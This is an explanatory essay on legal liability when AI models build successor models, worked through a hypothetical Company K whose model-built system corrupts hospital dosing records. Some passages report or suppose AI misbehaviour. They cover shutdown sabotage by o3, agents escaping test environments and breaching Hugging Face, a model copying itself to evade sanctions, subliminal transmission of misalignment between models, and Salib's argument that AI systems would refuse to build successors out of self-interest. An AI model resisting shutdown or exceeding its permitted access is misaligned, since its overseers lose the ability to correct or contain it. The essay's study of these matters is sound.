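Lopez would rely more on reputation. The AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* compares this to how people's records affect whether they can find work, borrow money or buy insurance. An AI system with a bad record would find it harder to do these things. Suppliers that provided computing power to malicious systems could be liable for the damage. The institute is building a reputation tracker called RNWY, so it has a stake in the idea.

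The sanction here is the loss of future business. Customers, lenders and insurers would impose it, and courts would act against careless suppliers. Model 3 could evade the sanction by copying itself and starting again under a new name. A credit system could make this less attractive by giving newcomers poor terms until they had built up a record, though honest new systems would get the same poor terms. Losing future business also wouldn't compensate a victim who never chose to deal with the system.

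A record could instead follow the whole model family. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional suggests giving agents permanent identifiers, freezing the assets of those that commit crimes, and excluding them from the legitimate economy. If enough agents built on one model offended, every ownerless agent built on that model could be excluded. The essay argues that this would give AI systems doing research at the labs a reason to align their successors well. This argument assumes that the present model's goals extend to what happens to later models.

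A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further, suggesting that a court could convict a model and make it illegal for anyone to run it for the length of its "sentence". The ban would also cover existing descendants unless their developer showed that they were much safer and sufficiently different. Retraining could be a condition of release, and large data centres might have to scan for similar weights. The penalty would mostly reduce the developer's revenue, but it would also apply to published models that other people were running.

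Other commenters objected that a company could lose a product because someone else had provoked the underlying model into a crime. The proposer replied that a court could be lenient if a person had worked hard to trick the model, and severe if the model had acted unprompted.

A more basic problem is that scanning for similar weights can miss successors. A lightly retrained copy of Model 2 has nearly the same weights as the original, but Model 3 does not if Model 2 trained it from scratch, even though Model 2 designed it and wrote its training data. To treat Model 3 as a descendant, a court would need records of how it was made, and K or Model 2 would have produced those records.

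### Which version should the law punish?

Deterrence works only if the penalty affects something that the system's goals depend on. Suppose ten copies of Model 3 all pursue the same goal. Shutting one down is a small setback, because the other nine carry on. If each copy pursues only its own task, a penalty on one gives the others little reason to change. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law has to use shared goals to decide what counts as one system, although nobody can yet read those goals reliably from a model's weights.

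Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by the research organisation Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. The model resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. This is fairly weak evidence, since models often react to small changes in wording for other reasons.

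They would avoid the problem by letting the A-corp's property define the unit. An AI manager that shared its key with a system pursuing different goals could lose the money it needed, so managers would have reason to be careful about which systems they shared keys with, and badly organised A-corps would go bankrupt. This could work for systems that need money over a long period, but a system that needed one hour of computing power to do its damage would have much less to lose.

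Arbel and colleagues argue that software doesn't have to fear punishment to respond to it, since a system that changes its plan when a tool becomes expensive may also change it when breaking the law becomes expensive. But this applies only to faults that the system can detect. If Model 3 could not detect that its doses were wrong, the threat of losing money from its wallet would not have corrected them.

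### Empty companies and compulsory insurance

Companies might use these proposals to avoid paying compensation. K could put Model 3 in an A-corp with $1 million in assets, take the profits out as dividends each year and leave the patients to recover only 2.5% of their losses. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have invested.

People already use ordinary companies to limit their personal liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi alleged that the owner had divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone was not enough to make the owner personally liable.

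Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could make an A-corp's owners pay if the owners had underfunded it or used it for fraud, and that K would remain liable for its own negligence in creating the model. They also want courts to tolerate such arrangements less than they do with ordinary companies. With those safeguards, an A-corp would add a defendant without removing K. Kahana's rule would be easier to abuse because it is designed to move liability away from the developer.

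Compulsory insurance is a simpler answer when a company does operate the system. The law usually requires insurance before anyone may drive a car, without treating the car as a person. If K had to insure Model 3 for $50 million, the patients could recover their full damages without the model owning anything. However, insurers might not sell that cover at a reasonable price.

The ownerless Model 3 is harder to insure because, unless the law lets it make contracts, there is nobody to buy the policy. If it had that right, it could buy a policy itself, and the hospital could refuse to deal with it until it had. This is a practical reason for some form of legal personality, but granting it also means accepting that a system may operate without an owner.

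Supporters disagree about whether to allow AI systems that have no human owner. Arbel and colleagues would require a human owner for every registered system. The Hyperdimensional essay argues that lawful ownerless systems should be allowed to trade, because a complete ban would push them into crime. Model 3 had an honest business before it corrupted the records, so a ban might have driven it to less careful customers. But letting it trade would also have helped it pay for more copies.

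The proposals differ more than their outcomes for the patients do. To take Model 3's future earnings as well as its $2 million, a court would have to let it keep working, which would leave a dangerous system in business. A ban on running the model would protect other patients but would not compensate these forty. Unless Model 3 had bought insurance, most of their compensation would have to come from the hospital.

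## Must a developer control a successor to be liable for it?

Some proposals to give AI systems duties of their own start from the idea that it is unfair to make a company answer for something it could not control. Matthias (2004) gave the best-known version of this idea in *The responsibility gap*, arguing that once machines learn for themselves, there may be nobody whom society can justly hold responsible for what they do.

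### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. For ordinary products, the instructions determine who has control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Machines that learn do not fit this division because they change their own rules while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias thinks societies can't realistically give up such machines, so they will face more and more harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

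His most extreme case is genetic programming, in which simulated evolution writes the software. The programmer loses even the little control he has over other learning systems, and creates "a machine that programs itself". Company K's process is similar, but Model 1 takes the place of simulated evolution.

The argument is convincing about blame. If no review could have caught the fault in Model 3, K's engineers may have done nothing wrong, and it would be unjust to blame them. But Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and people are often legally liable for harm they aren't morally to blame for. A court that makes the owner of a well-caged tiger pay a victim is deciding who bears a loss that somebody has to bear, not condemning the owner. If K doesn't pay for the corrupted doses, the loss falls on the hospital or the forty patients, who had even less control over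 Model 3.

Matthias also looks for control over the particular act that caused the harm. K did not control the change to the dosing data, but it chose whether to have Model 1 build Model 2, how closely to check the work, and whether to sell the result to a hospital. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift company might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, though he adds that there may be no safer kind to sell. K had a safer option, since it could have kept Model 3 out of hospitals.

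### Employers and their employees

Employers have long been liable for acts they could not control. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival company's bus. His employer had forbidden this in writing but still had to pay for the damage, because he had been doing his job. An employer avoids liability only if the employee was on what one judge called "a frolic of his own". If the same rule applied to AI agents, OpenAI would probably be liable for the Hugging Face breach, because its agents were trying to pass a test the company had set them.

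According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, the rule, called vicarious liability, does not apply to AI agents in English law. The Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on harm from AI on 7 July 2026. The statement isn't binding, but courts are likely to consider it. As Mishcon de Reya explains, under this rule an employer answers for a wrong that another legal person has committed, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for what its staff do with AI, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

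This creates a gap in K's case. If a careless human engineer had introduced the fault, K would be liable for the engineer's mistake even if its managers had done everything right. If Model 1 makes the same mistake, the patients can't hold K liable on that basis and have to show that K or one of its staff was careless. The results differ because the engineer is a person and Model 1 isn't, even though K's control over the work may be much the same in both cases.

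The patients could also claim against the hospital, because English law gives hospitals a duty to treat patients safely that they can't pass on to anyone else. The taskforce thinks a hospital would probably be liable if an AI system caused harm covered by this duty, even if the hospital had not been careless in using it. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the example of a health service trust that buys a faulty diagnostic tool and can't escape liability by blaming the developer. In England, K's patients could probably recover from the hospital, even though it had less control over Model 3 than K did. The hospital would then have to recover the money from K, most likely under their contract.

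### Animals that escape

An animal has no legal personality either, so the rules on animals avoid that difficulty. Under Britain's *Animals Act 1971*, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the damage it causes, with a few exceptions. American common law is similar. In *Canefox v. Crenshaw* (1857), a Missouri court quoted the old English rule that an owner must pay if wild animals escape, "though he uses his diligence to keep them up" (reprinted in vLex's *Section 12.54 Strict Liability*, 2016). But courts have more often held governments that run zoos liable only for negligence, according to a paper on zoos from the Alaska Legislature.

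Courts treat keepers of tamer species more leniently. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords held the owner of an escaped horse liable for its collision with a car. But Tozers' *Liability For Escaping Animals* describes a later case in which the Court of Appeal found for the owner of a cow that had killed a driver. For such species, the claimant usually has to show that the animal had an unusual trait, or one that appears only at particular times, and that the keeper knew about it. A developer that has already watched its agents break out of test environments would find it hard to deny knowing about such a trait.

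A keeper who loses an animal remains liable for it. Under section 6 of the *Animals Act 1971*, the last keeper remains the keeper until someone else owns or possesses the animal. A person who catches a stray only to prevent damage, or to return it, does not take over the liability. In the United States, the captor of a wild animal can lose ownership and still be liable, according to a commentary on escaped monkeys in South Carolina by the law professors Angela Fernandez and Justin Marceau (quoted in University of Toronto Faculty of Law, 2024). They add that loss of ownership is especially likely if the animal joins a wild population.

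Neither country applies these rules to software, but a legislature could copy them. Under such a law, if Model 3 had copied itself out of K's computers and nobody else had taken charge of it, K would remain liable for it despite having no power over it. A cloud company that isolated a copy to stop it doing harm would not become liable, since companies might otherwise hesitate to help.

The comparison is less useful for successors. If an escaped tiger has cubs in the wild, the zoo has never owned or possessed them, so it probably isn't their keeper under the British Act. A model trained by the escaped Model 3 would be in the same position. To make K liable for that model, a legislature would have to extend the rule to offspring and decide how many generations it covers.

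### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has rejected the simplest version of Matthias's argument. AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

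TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They said they understood its aim but feared that courts might exclude any evidence about what an AI system had done, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its June analysis of the bill, that defendants could still present such evidence. The version the committee described had no express exception for this evidence, but the final law has one that closely follows the opponents' list.

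The committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully. Its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's, in the case about a chatbot that promised a discount. One supporter of the bill, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, pointed out that it would not make claims easier to prove.

AB 316 therefore changes less than its wording might suggest. K could not avoid responsibility just by showing that Model 2 introduced the fault by itself. K would have to show something about this particular harm. It could still argue that no reasonable review would have caught the fault, and Model 2's autonomy would be part of the evidence.

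K might also claim that it never "developed" Model 3, because Model 2 did. This argument is unlikely to succeed, since K had Model 3 trained and then sold it. Even if it did succeed, K had used Model 2, and the patients could claim that Model 2's work harmed them.

The exception for other people's fault could reduce what K owes. Suppose the patients' $40 million consists of $25 million for medical bills and lost earnings and $15 million for pain and suffering. A jury finds K and the hospital negligent and assigns 70% of the fault to K and 30% to the hospital. Under California's general rules on shared fault, the patients could collect the whole $25 million from K, but only 70% of the $15 million ($10.5 million). K would pay at most $35.5 million, and the patients would have to get the other $4.5 million from the hospital.

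### The British view of autonomous systems

The UK taskforce, nearly contradicting Matthias, considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on the system's abilities, its degree of autonomy, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* sums up the position: the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does.

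This makes sense when there is no human wrongdoer to blame instead. A criminal's decision to stab someone usually breaks the chain of causation between the knife's manufacturer and the injury. The taskforce would treat most misuse of AI, especially of general-purpose models, the same way. When a system acts autonomously, no other person has made such a decision. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that it may then be unclear who else the law could hold responsible.

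The exception for unforeseeable acts may be hard for a developer to use. If K tells a judge that nobody can predict what its models will do, the judge may answer that K should have expected surprises. But K is not liable for every surprise. It would probably be liable for the wrong doses, which were a foreseeable kind of harm. If Model 3 had instead persuaded nurses to invest in a fraudulent company, K could better argue that acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

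The patients would still have to prove negligence. English product liability law mainly covers AI inside physical products such as household appliances, so K's software would probably fall outside it. The taskforce accepts that where nobody is at fault and no special rule applies, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". Here, the patients would bear the loss unless they could recover it from the hospital. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing whether product liability should cover software.

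### What "control" means in the EU directive

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends product liability to software. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new directive would apply if K placed Model 3 on the EU market in 2027 by selling it to a hospital.

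K would be the manufacturer of Model 3. The definition in Article 4(10) includes any company that develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or develops it for its own use. The company need not have understood the design, so K could not avoid the role by pointing to Model 2's work.

The directive does refer to control, but in a much weaker sense than Matthias's. Under Article 4(5), a product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes or authorises changes to it, or can supply software updates. Model 3 would therefore be within K's control for as long as K could send the hospital an update, even if nobody at K could predict what the model would do next.

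This control mainly extends K's liability over time. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Without this control, K could use the defence for later defects, but it would still be liable for any defect that Model 3 had when K sold it.

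Article 7(2)(c) also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold when they decide whether it is defective. Recital 32 explains that people may expect software to be designed to avoid dangerous behaviour, so a manufacturer whose design gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The recital treats the unpredictability as something the manufacturer chose to build in, whereas Matthias thought a manufacturer should not have to answer for a machine it couldn't predict.

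The patients would still have to prove a defect. The recital clearly covers a Model 3 that starts corrupting doses after learning from the hospital's records. In the original case, Model 3 had the fault from the beginning, so the patients would not need the recital. They could rely on the basic rule that a product must be as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

### The patients' claim and the hospital's

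The patients would have a much easier case under the directive than in negligence, because they would have to prove only a defect, their harm and the causal link between the two.

Several presumptions would help the patients. A court must presume a defect if the patients show that an obvious malfunction injured them in ordinary use, or if K fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to hand over. Under Article 10(4), if the product's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, even with K's disclosures, the patients need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, so they would not have to explain how Model 3 works. K could try to rebut the presumption, for example with logs showing that a nurse had typed in the wrong figures.

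K could not reduce its payment to the patients by proving that the hospital should have noticed the wrong doses. Under Article 13, only fault by the injured people, or by someone they are responsible for, can lower the award. K would owe them the full $40 million, compared with at most $35.5 million in the Californian example. K might recover some of this from the hospital under national law, but it would bear the risk that the hospital couldn't pay.

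The hospital itself could not use the directive to recover its $60 million. Only natural persons, meaning human beings, have a right to compensation, and pure economic loss does not qualify. The directive covers corrupted data only if the data is not used for professional purposes, so the hospital could not claim the cost of restoring its records either. It would need a claim under its contract or another branch of national law. For the same reasons, the directive would have been little use to a company like Hugging Face after a break-in.

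### Is Model 3 a new product or a modified one?

Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification as a change to a product already on the market or in service. EU or national safety rules may determine which changes are substantial. If they set no threshold, a change is substantial when it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

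Model 3 is more naturally seen as a new product than as a modified Model 2. Model 2 trained it separately, and K had never sold Model 2, so there was no product on the market to modify. K is liable as the manufacturer of Model 3 in the ordinary way.

The classification would matter if Model 3 retrained itself at the hospital into what K's staff might call Model 4. If the retraining were a substantial modification, the law would treat the result as a new product that entered the market at the time of the change. K would remain liable if it had authorised the retraining or could still supply updates. The change would also restart the ten-year period after which most claims expire. A company that let its products improve themselves every year might therefore never reach the end of that period.

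If K predicted in its first risk assessment that Model 3 would rewrite how it handled prescriptions, the change might not count as a substantial modification under the two-part test. But K would gain little from this, because it would still be liable for defects in software within its control. The patients could also use the assessment as evidence that K had expected the change.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

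K's most promising defence is Article 11(1)(e), under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. K might argue that the cause was somewhere in the billions of words of training data that Model 2 had written, and that no known method could have found it.

But K would have to show that the *defect*, rather than its cause, was undiscoverable. K could have found the corrupted doses without understanding the model, by giving it some records and comparing the results with the originals. The test is also objective, so a court would consider the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, even if K's own staff knew less.

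A rare fault makes the argument harder. Suppose Model 3 corrupts one record in a million, at random. If K tests *n* records, its chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

The chance is about 10% with 100,000 records and about 95% with three million. A test of that size might be expensive, but the article makes no exception for expense, so the defence would probably fail. K's defence would be more likely to succeed if Model 3 behaved perfectly in every test and failed only under conditions that nobody knew how to reproduce.

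Even then, K might lose. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered an equivalent defence under the old directive, after a bottle of mineral water exploded and injured a child. It held that the defence did not apply to a known type of danger merely because nobody could find every faulty bottle. A court could similarly reject K's defence because developers know AI systems can pass faults to their successors, even if they can't find every fault. K could reply that the bottler knew to look for damaged bottles, while a fault from a previous model could be almost anything.

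K's continuing control could weaken the defence further, because the article also refers to the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control. If, eight months after the sale, researchers published a way to find such faults, and the patients suffered harm in the tenth month, K would probably have to explain why it had not used the method and sent an update.

Article 18 also lets countries exclude this defence. They may keep existing exclusions, such as Finland's and Luxembourg's under the old directive. A country that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of products and justify it in the public interest. To protect patients from successors, a country could therefore exclude the defence for medical software built largely by AI systems.

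### Did K ever put Model 2 into service?

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed a product on the market or put it into service. K never sold or released Model 2, so it never placed the model on the market. Putting into service is broader. Article 4(9) defines it as the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if the product has not already been placed on the market. The recitals give lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products that may be put into service without first being placed on the market.

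K's use of Model 2 to build software for sale looks commercial. Article 4(10) expressly includes companies that develop products for their own use, and that inclusion would have little effect if such products could never fall within the directive. So if K ran Model 2 in a data centre in Dublin, a court might well decide that K had put it into service. K would argue that it was doing research and had not yet begun to use a finished product.

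If K ran Model 2 only in Nevada, its first use did not take place in the EU and K would probably have a complete defence. The outcome is less clear if the computers were in Nevada but the engineers giving Model 2 instructions were in Paris.

None of this should affect Model 3's patients, since K sold Model 3. It would matter if Model 2 injured someone directly, for example by escaping from a test and interfering with a hospital's equipment. The injured patients might be able to claim if K had run the model in Dublin, but not if K had run it in Nevada.

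The AI Act is similarly unclear about Model 2, but the European Commission's non-binding *General FAQ* supports the broader reading. According to the FAQ, a company can place a model on the market by using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

### When an outsider changes the model

Someone other than K could also change K's model. Under Article 8(2) of the product liability directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is also treated as a manufacturer. That person can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product the modification did not affect.

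The AI Act uses a different test, based on computing power. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. An outsider who modifies the model becomes its provider only if the change is significant, which the Commission generally presumes when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the outsider can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

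Suppose K trained Model 1 with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and published its weights. A third of that is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and a third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The table shows how the presumption would apply to three outsiders.

| Outsider's training | Share of K's training | Provider if K's figure is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ operations | 0.001% | No | No |
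| 10²⁵ operations | 12.5% | No | Yes |
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 37.5% | Yes | Yes |

The outsider in the middle row is a provider only if K has kept its figure secret, even though the modified model is the same either way. The rule may also miss gradual change. If ten companies modified the model in turn, each using 10²⁵ operations, together they would use more computing power than K did. Yet perhaps none of them would become a provider, at least if the Commission compared each company's work separately with K's original training.

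The Commission wanted a high threshold so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it. Even an outsider whose modification reaches the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data.

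Computing power is a poor measure of danger, though. The outsider in the first row might use 10²¹ operations to remove Model 1's safeguards and turn it into a tool for prescribing drugs. The outsider would probably not become a provider of the general-purpose model, but could well be a manufacturer under the product liability directive, because the change gave the model a new purpose and made it more dangerous. The guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so their one-third test cannot be used in liability cases.

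K would be liable to victims if the defect was already in the model when K supplied it commercially. If the outsider created the defect, the result could depend on K's licence. A manufacturer has control over changes that it authorises or consents to, and a licence that expressly invites people to modify the model looks like consent. But under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the connection of another company's component merely by making it possible or failing to forbid it, and K would argue that the same applies to modifications. If that argument succeeded, victims would have a claim only against the outsider.

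K would be in a stronger position if the outsider had used Model 1 to train a separate model. That successor would not be a modification of K's product, and K would not be its manufacturer. The victims would have to argue that Model 1 was itself defective, like a faulty machine tool, and that its defect had passed into the successor.

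## How far developers can predict and constrain the models their AI builds

Company K leaves almost all its development to its models. Real developers automate less, so the example applies to them only to the extent that they have automated their work. How the law should treat them also depends on whether anyone can reliably shape a model that another model builds.

### How much of the research AI does

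Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate appears in its September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Anthropic collected about 15,000 development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded each category from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). Claude led 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached the top grade.

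Claude graded Claude's work, so the two models may share blind spots. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators into the company to check such figures.

By this estimate, people did more than supervise in roughly three quarters of the work. If a fault arose in that work, a victim might be able to identify a careless employee and hold the company liable as the employer. K's patients can't do that, because Model 1 did everything except approve the summary.

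OpenAI counts completed tasks instead. In its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users.

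The 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not work they kept for themselves. It also leaves plenty for people to do. If a project needed five such tasks and their outcomes were independent, the agents would complete all five unaided only about 2% of the time. According to OpenAI's September report, people also still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

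The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access, and had to come up with the ideas, run the experiments and analyse the results.

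Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. When Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains that did not come from the method itself, the figure fell to 15%. Two newer models did not match the human method either, although they had probably seen the paper during training. This was a single task, and a model that is poor at inventing methods may still be good at the many smaller jobs that go into building a successor. K's fault could easily have come from one of those jobs.

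Automation can also speed up development without replacing anybody. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

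The estimate, though, ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders also can't easily check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers, so it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

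A court would find it hard to establish how automated the industry is. Toner and colleagues observed that almost all the public evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect what happens in practice. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added that the model abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

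### Traits that pass from one model to the next

If a successor simply resembled the model that built it, a developer could predict its faults by studying that model. Experiments from 2025 suggest that a successor can inherit a trait, but that people may be unable to see this happening.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a small OpenAI model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained another copy of the model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned an animal.

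The researchers repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, meaning one that acted against its developers' intentions. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The trait mostly did not pass to the student when the teacher and the student started from different models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If the teacher and the student start with the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

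A developer such as K could therefore, as a precaution, have one model write the training data and build the successor from an unrelated one. The successor could still learn ordinary mistakes in the training examples, such as wrong doses, but a reviewer has some chance of noticing those. A reviewer has almost no chance of noticing a love of owls in a list of numbers.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

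The effects over several generations are much less clear. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the prospect of an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. The company said this was not inevitable but might increase the risk of losing control. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also warned that occasional misalignment might become more common and harder to understand with each generation until people lost control.

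Whether misalignment builds up depends on what each round of training does to it. Suppose Model 1 misbehaves in 0.1% of its tasks and each generation multiplies the rate by *m*. After *n* more generations the rate is

0.1% × *m*ⁿ.

If *m* is 2, the rate reaches 3.2% after five generations. If *m* is 0.5, it falls to about 0.003%, and K would have good reason to think that its later models were safer than its first. The owl experiments don't show which value is more realistic, because they cover only one step from teacher to student, and the student trained only on the teacher's numbers. A commercial model learns from many sources and then goes through safety training.

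### Whether safety training carries over

A developer can't train a successor for every situation it will meet, so it needs training whose effects carry over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that some training of older Claude models does this. They trained one model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explains how the model should act and why.

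In one experiment, training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. This matters for negligence because a developer might offer a good test score as proof of care. If K had trained Model 3 on examples much like its safety test, passing the test would prove very little, and K should have known that.

The May results don't establish a general solution. In December Jack Lindsey wrote in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's remark is a researcher's judgment rather than an experimental result, but it is more credible because it comes from inside a company with an obvious interest in being able to say the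 opposite.

AI may also help to fix alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

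Such agents could lower B, the burden of a precaution in Hand's formula. A developer has less excuse for leaving in a known fault that it can have fixed cheaply. However, the agents needed a failure that somebody had already defined and could measure. They could probably have reduced K's dosing errors once K had a test for them, but they would have been much less useful before anyone thought to look for those errors.

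The models did worse at deciding what to look for, which takes judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about five percentage points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

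A company that lets a model choose its safety research therefore has little evidence that the model chooses well. If people match the experts' labels only about three quarters of the time, expert witnesses in a negligence case may well disagree about which precautions a careful developer would have taken.

Most of these experiments used small models or narrow tests, and none followed a commercial model through several generations of automated development. K's lawyers could argue that the owl study doesn't apply to a model many times larger. The patients could answer that K sold the model without any better evidence.

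### Salib's argument that AI may avoid building its successor

All of this assumes that a model will build a successor if someone asks it to. The law professor Peter Salib questions that assumption in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He starts from the usual argument that a highly capable AI system with the wrong goals would be dangerous to people, and points out that it would be dangerous to a less capable AI system for the same reasons.

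Copying an AI system's goals into its successor might not protect the original system. Suppose the original's goal is to make as many paper clips as it can *itself*. A successor with the same goal would also try to make the clips itself, so the two would compete for steel, and the stronger one would win.

Giving an AI system and its successor the same goal might not work either. Models often learn something slightly different from what their training rewards, so a system that builds a successor can't predict with certainty what the successor will learn. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the system kept collecting keys it had no use for.

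Salib then asks in what order an AI system would acquire three abilities: seeing this danger, improving AI, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. He thinks seeing the danger is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and alignment is the hardest, since nobody has managed it. A system able to build a better successor would therefore know the risk but not how to avoid it, and would choose not to build one. He predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AI systems.

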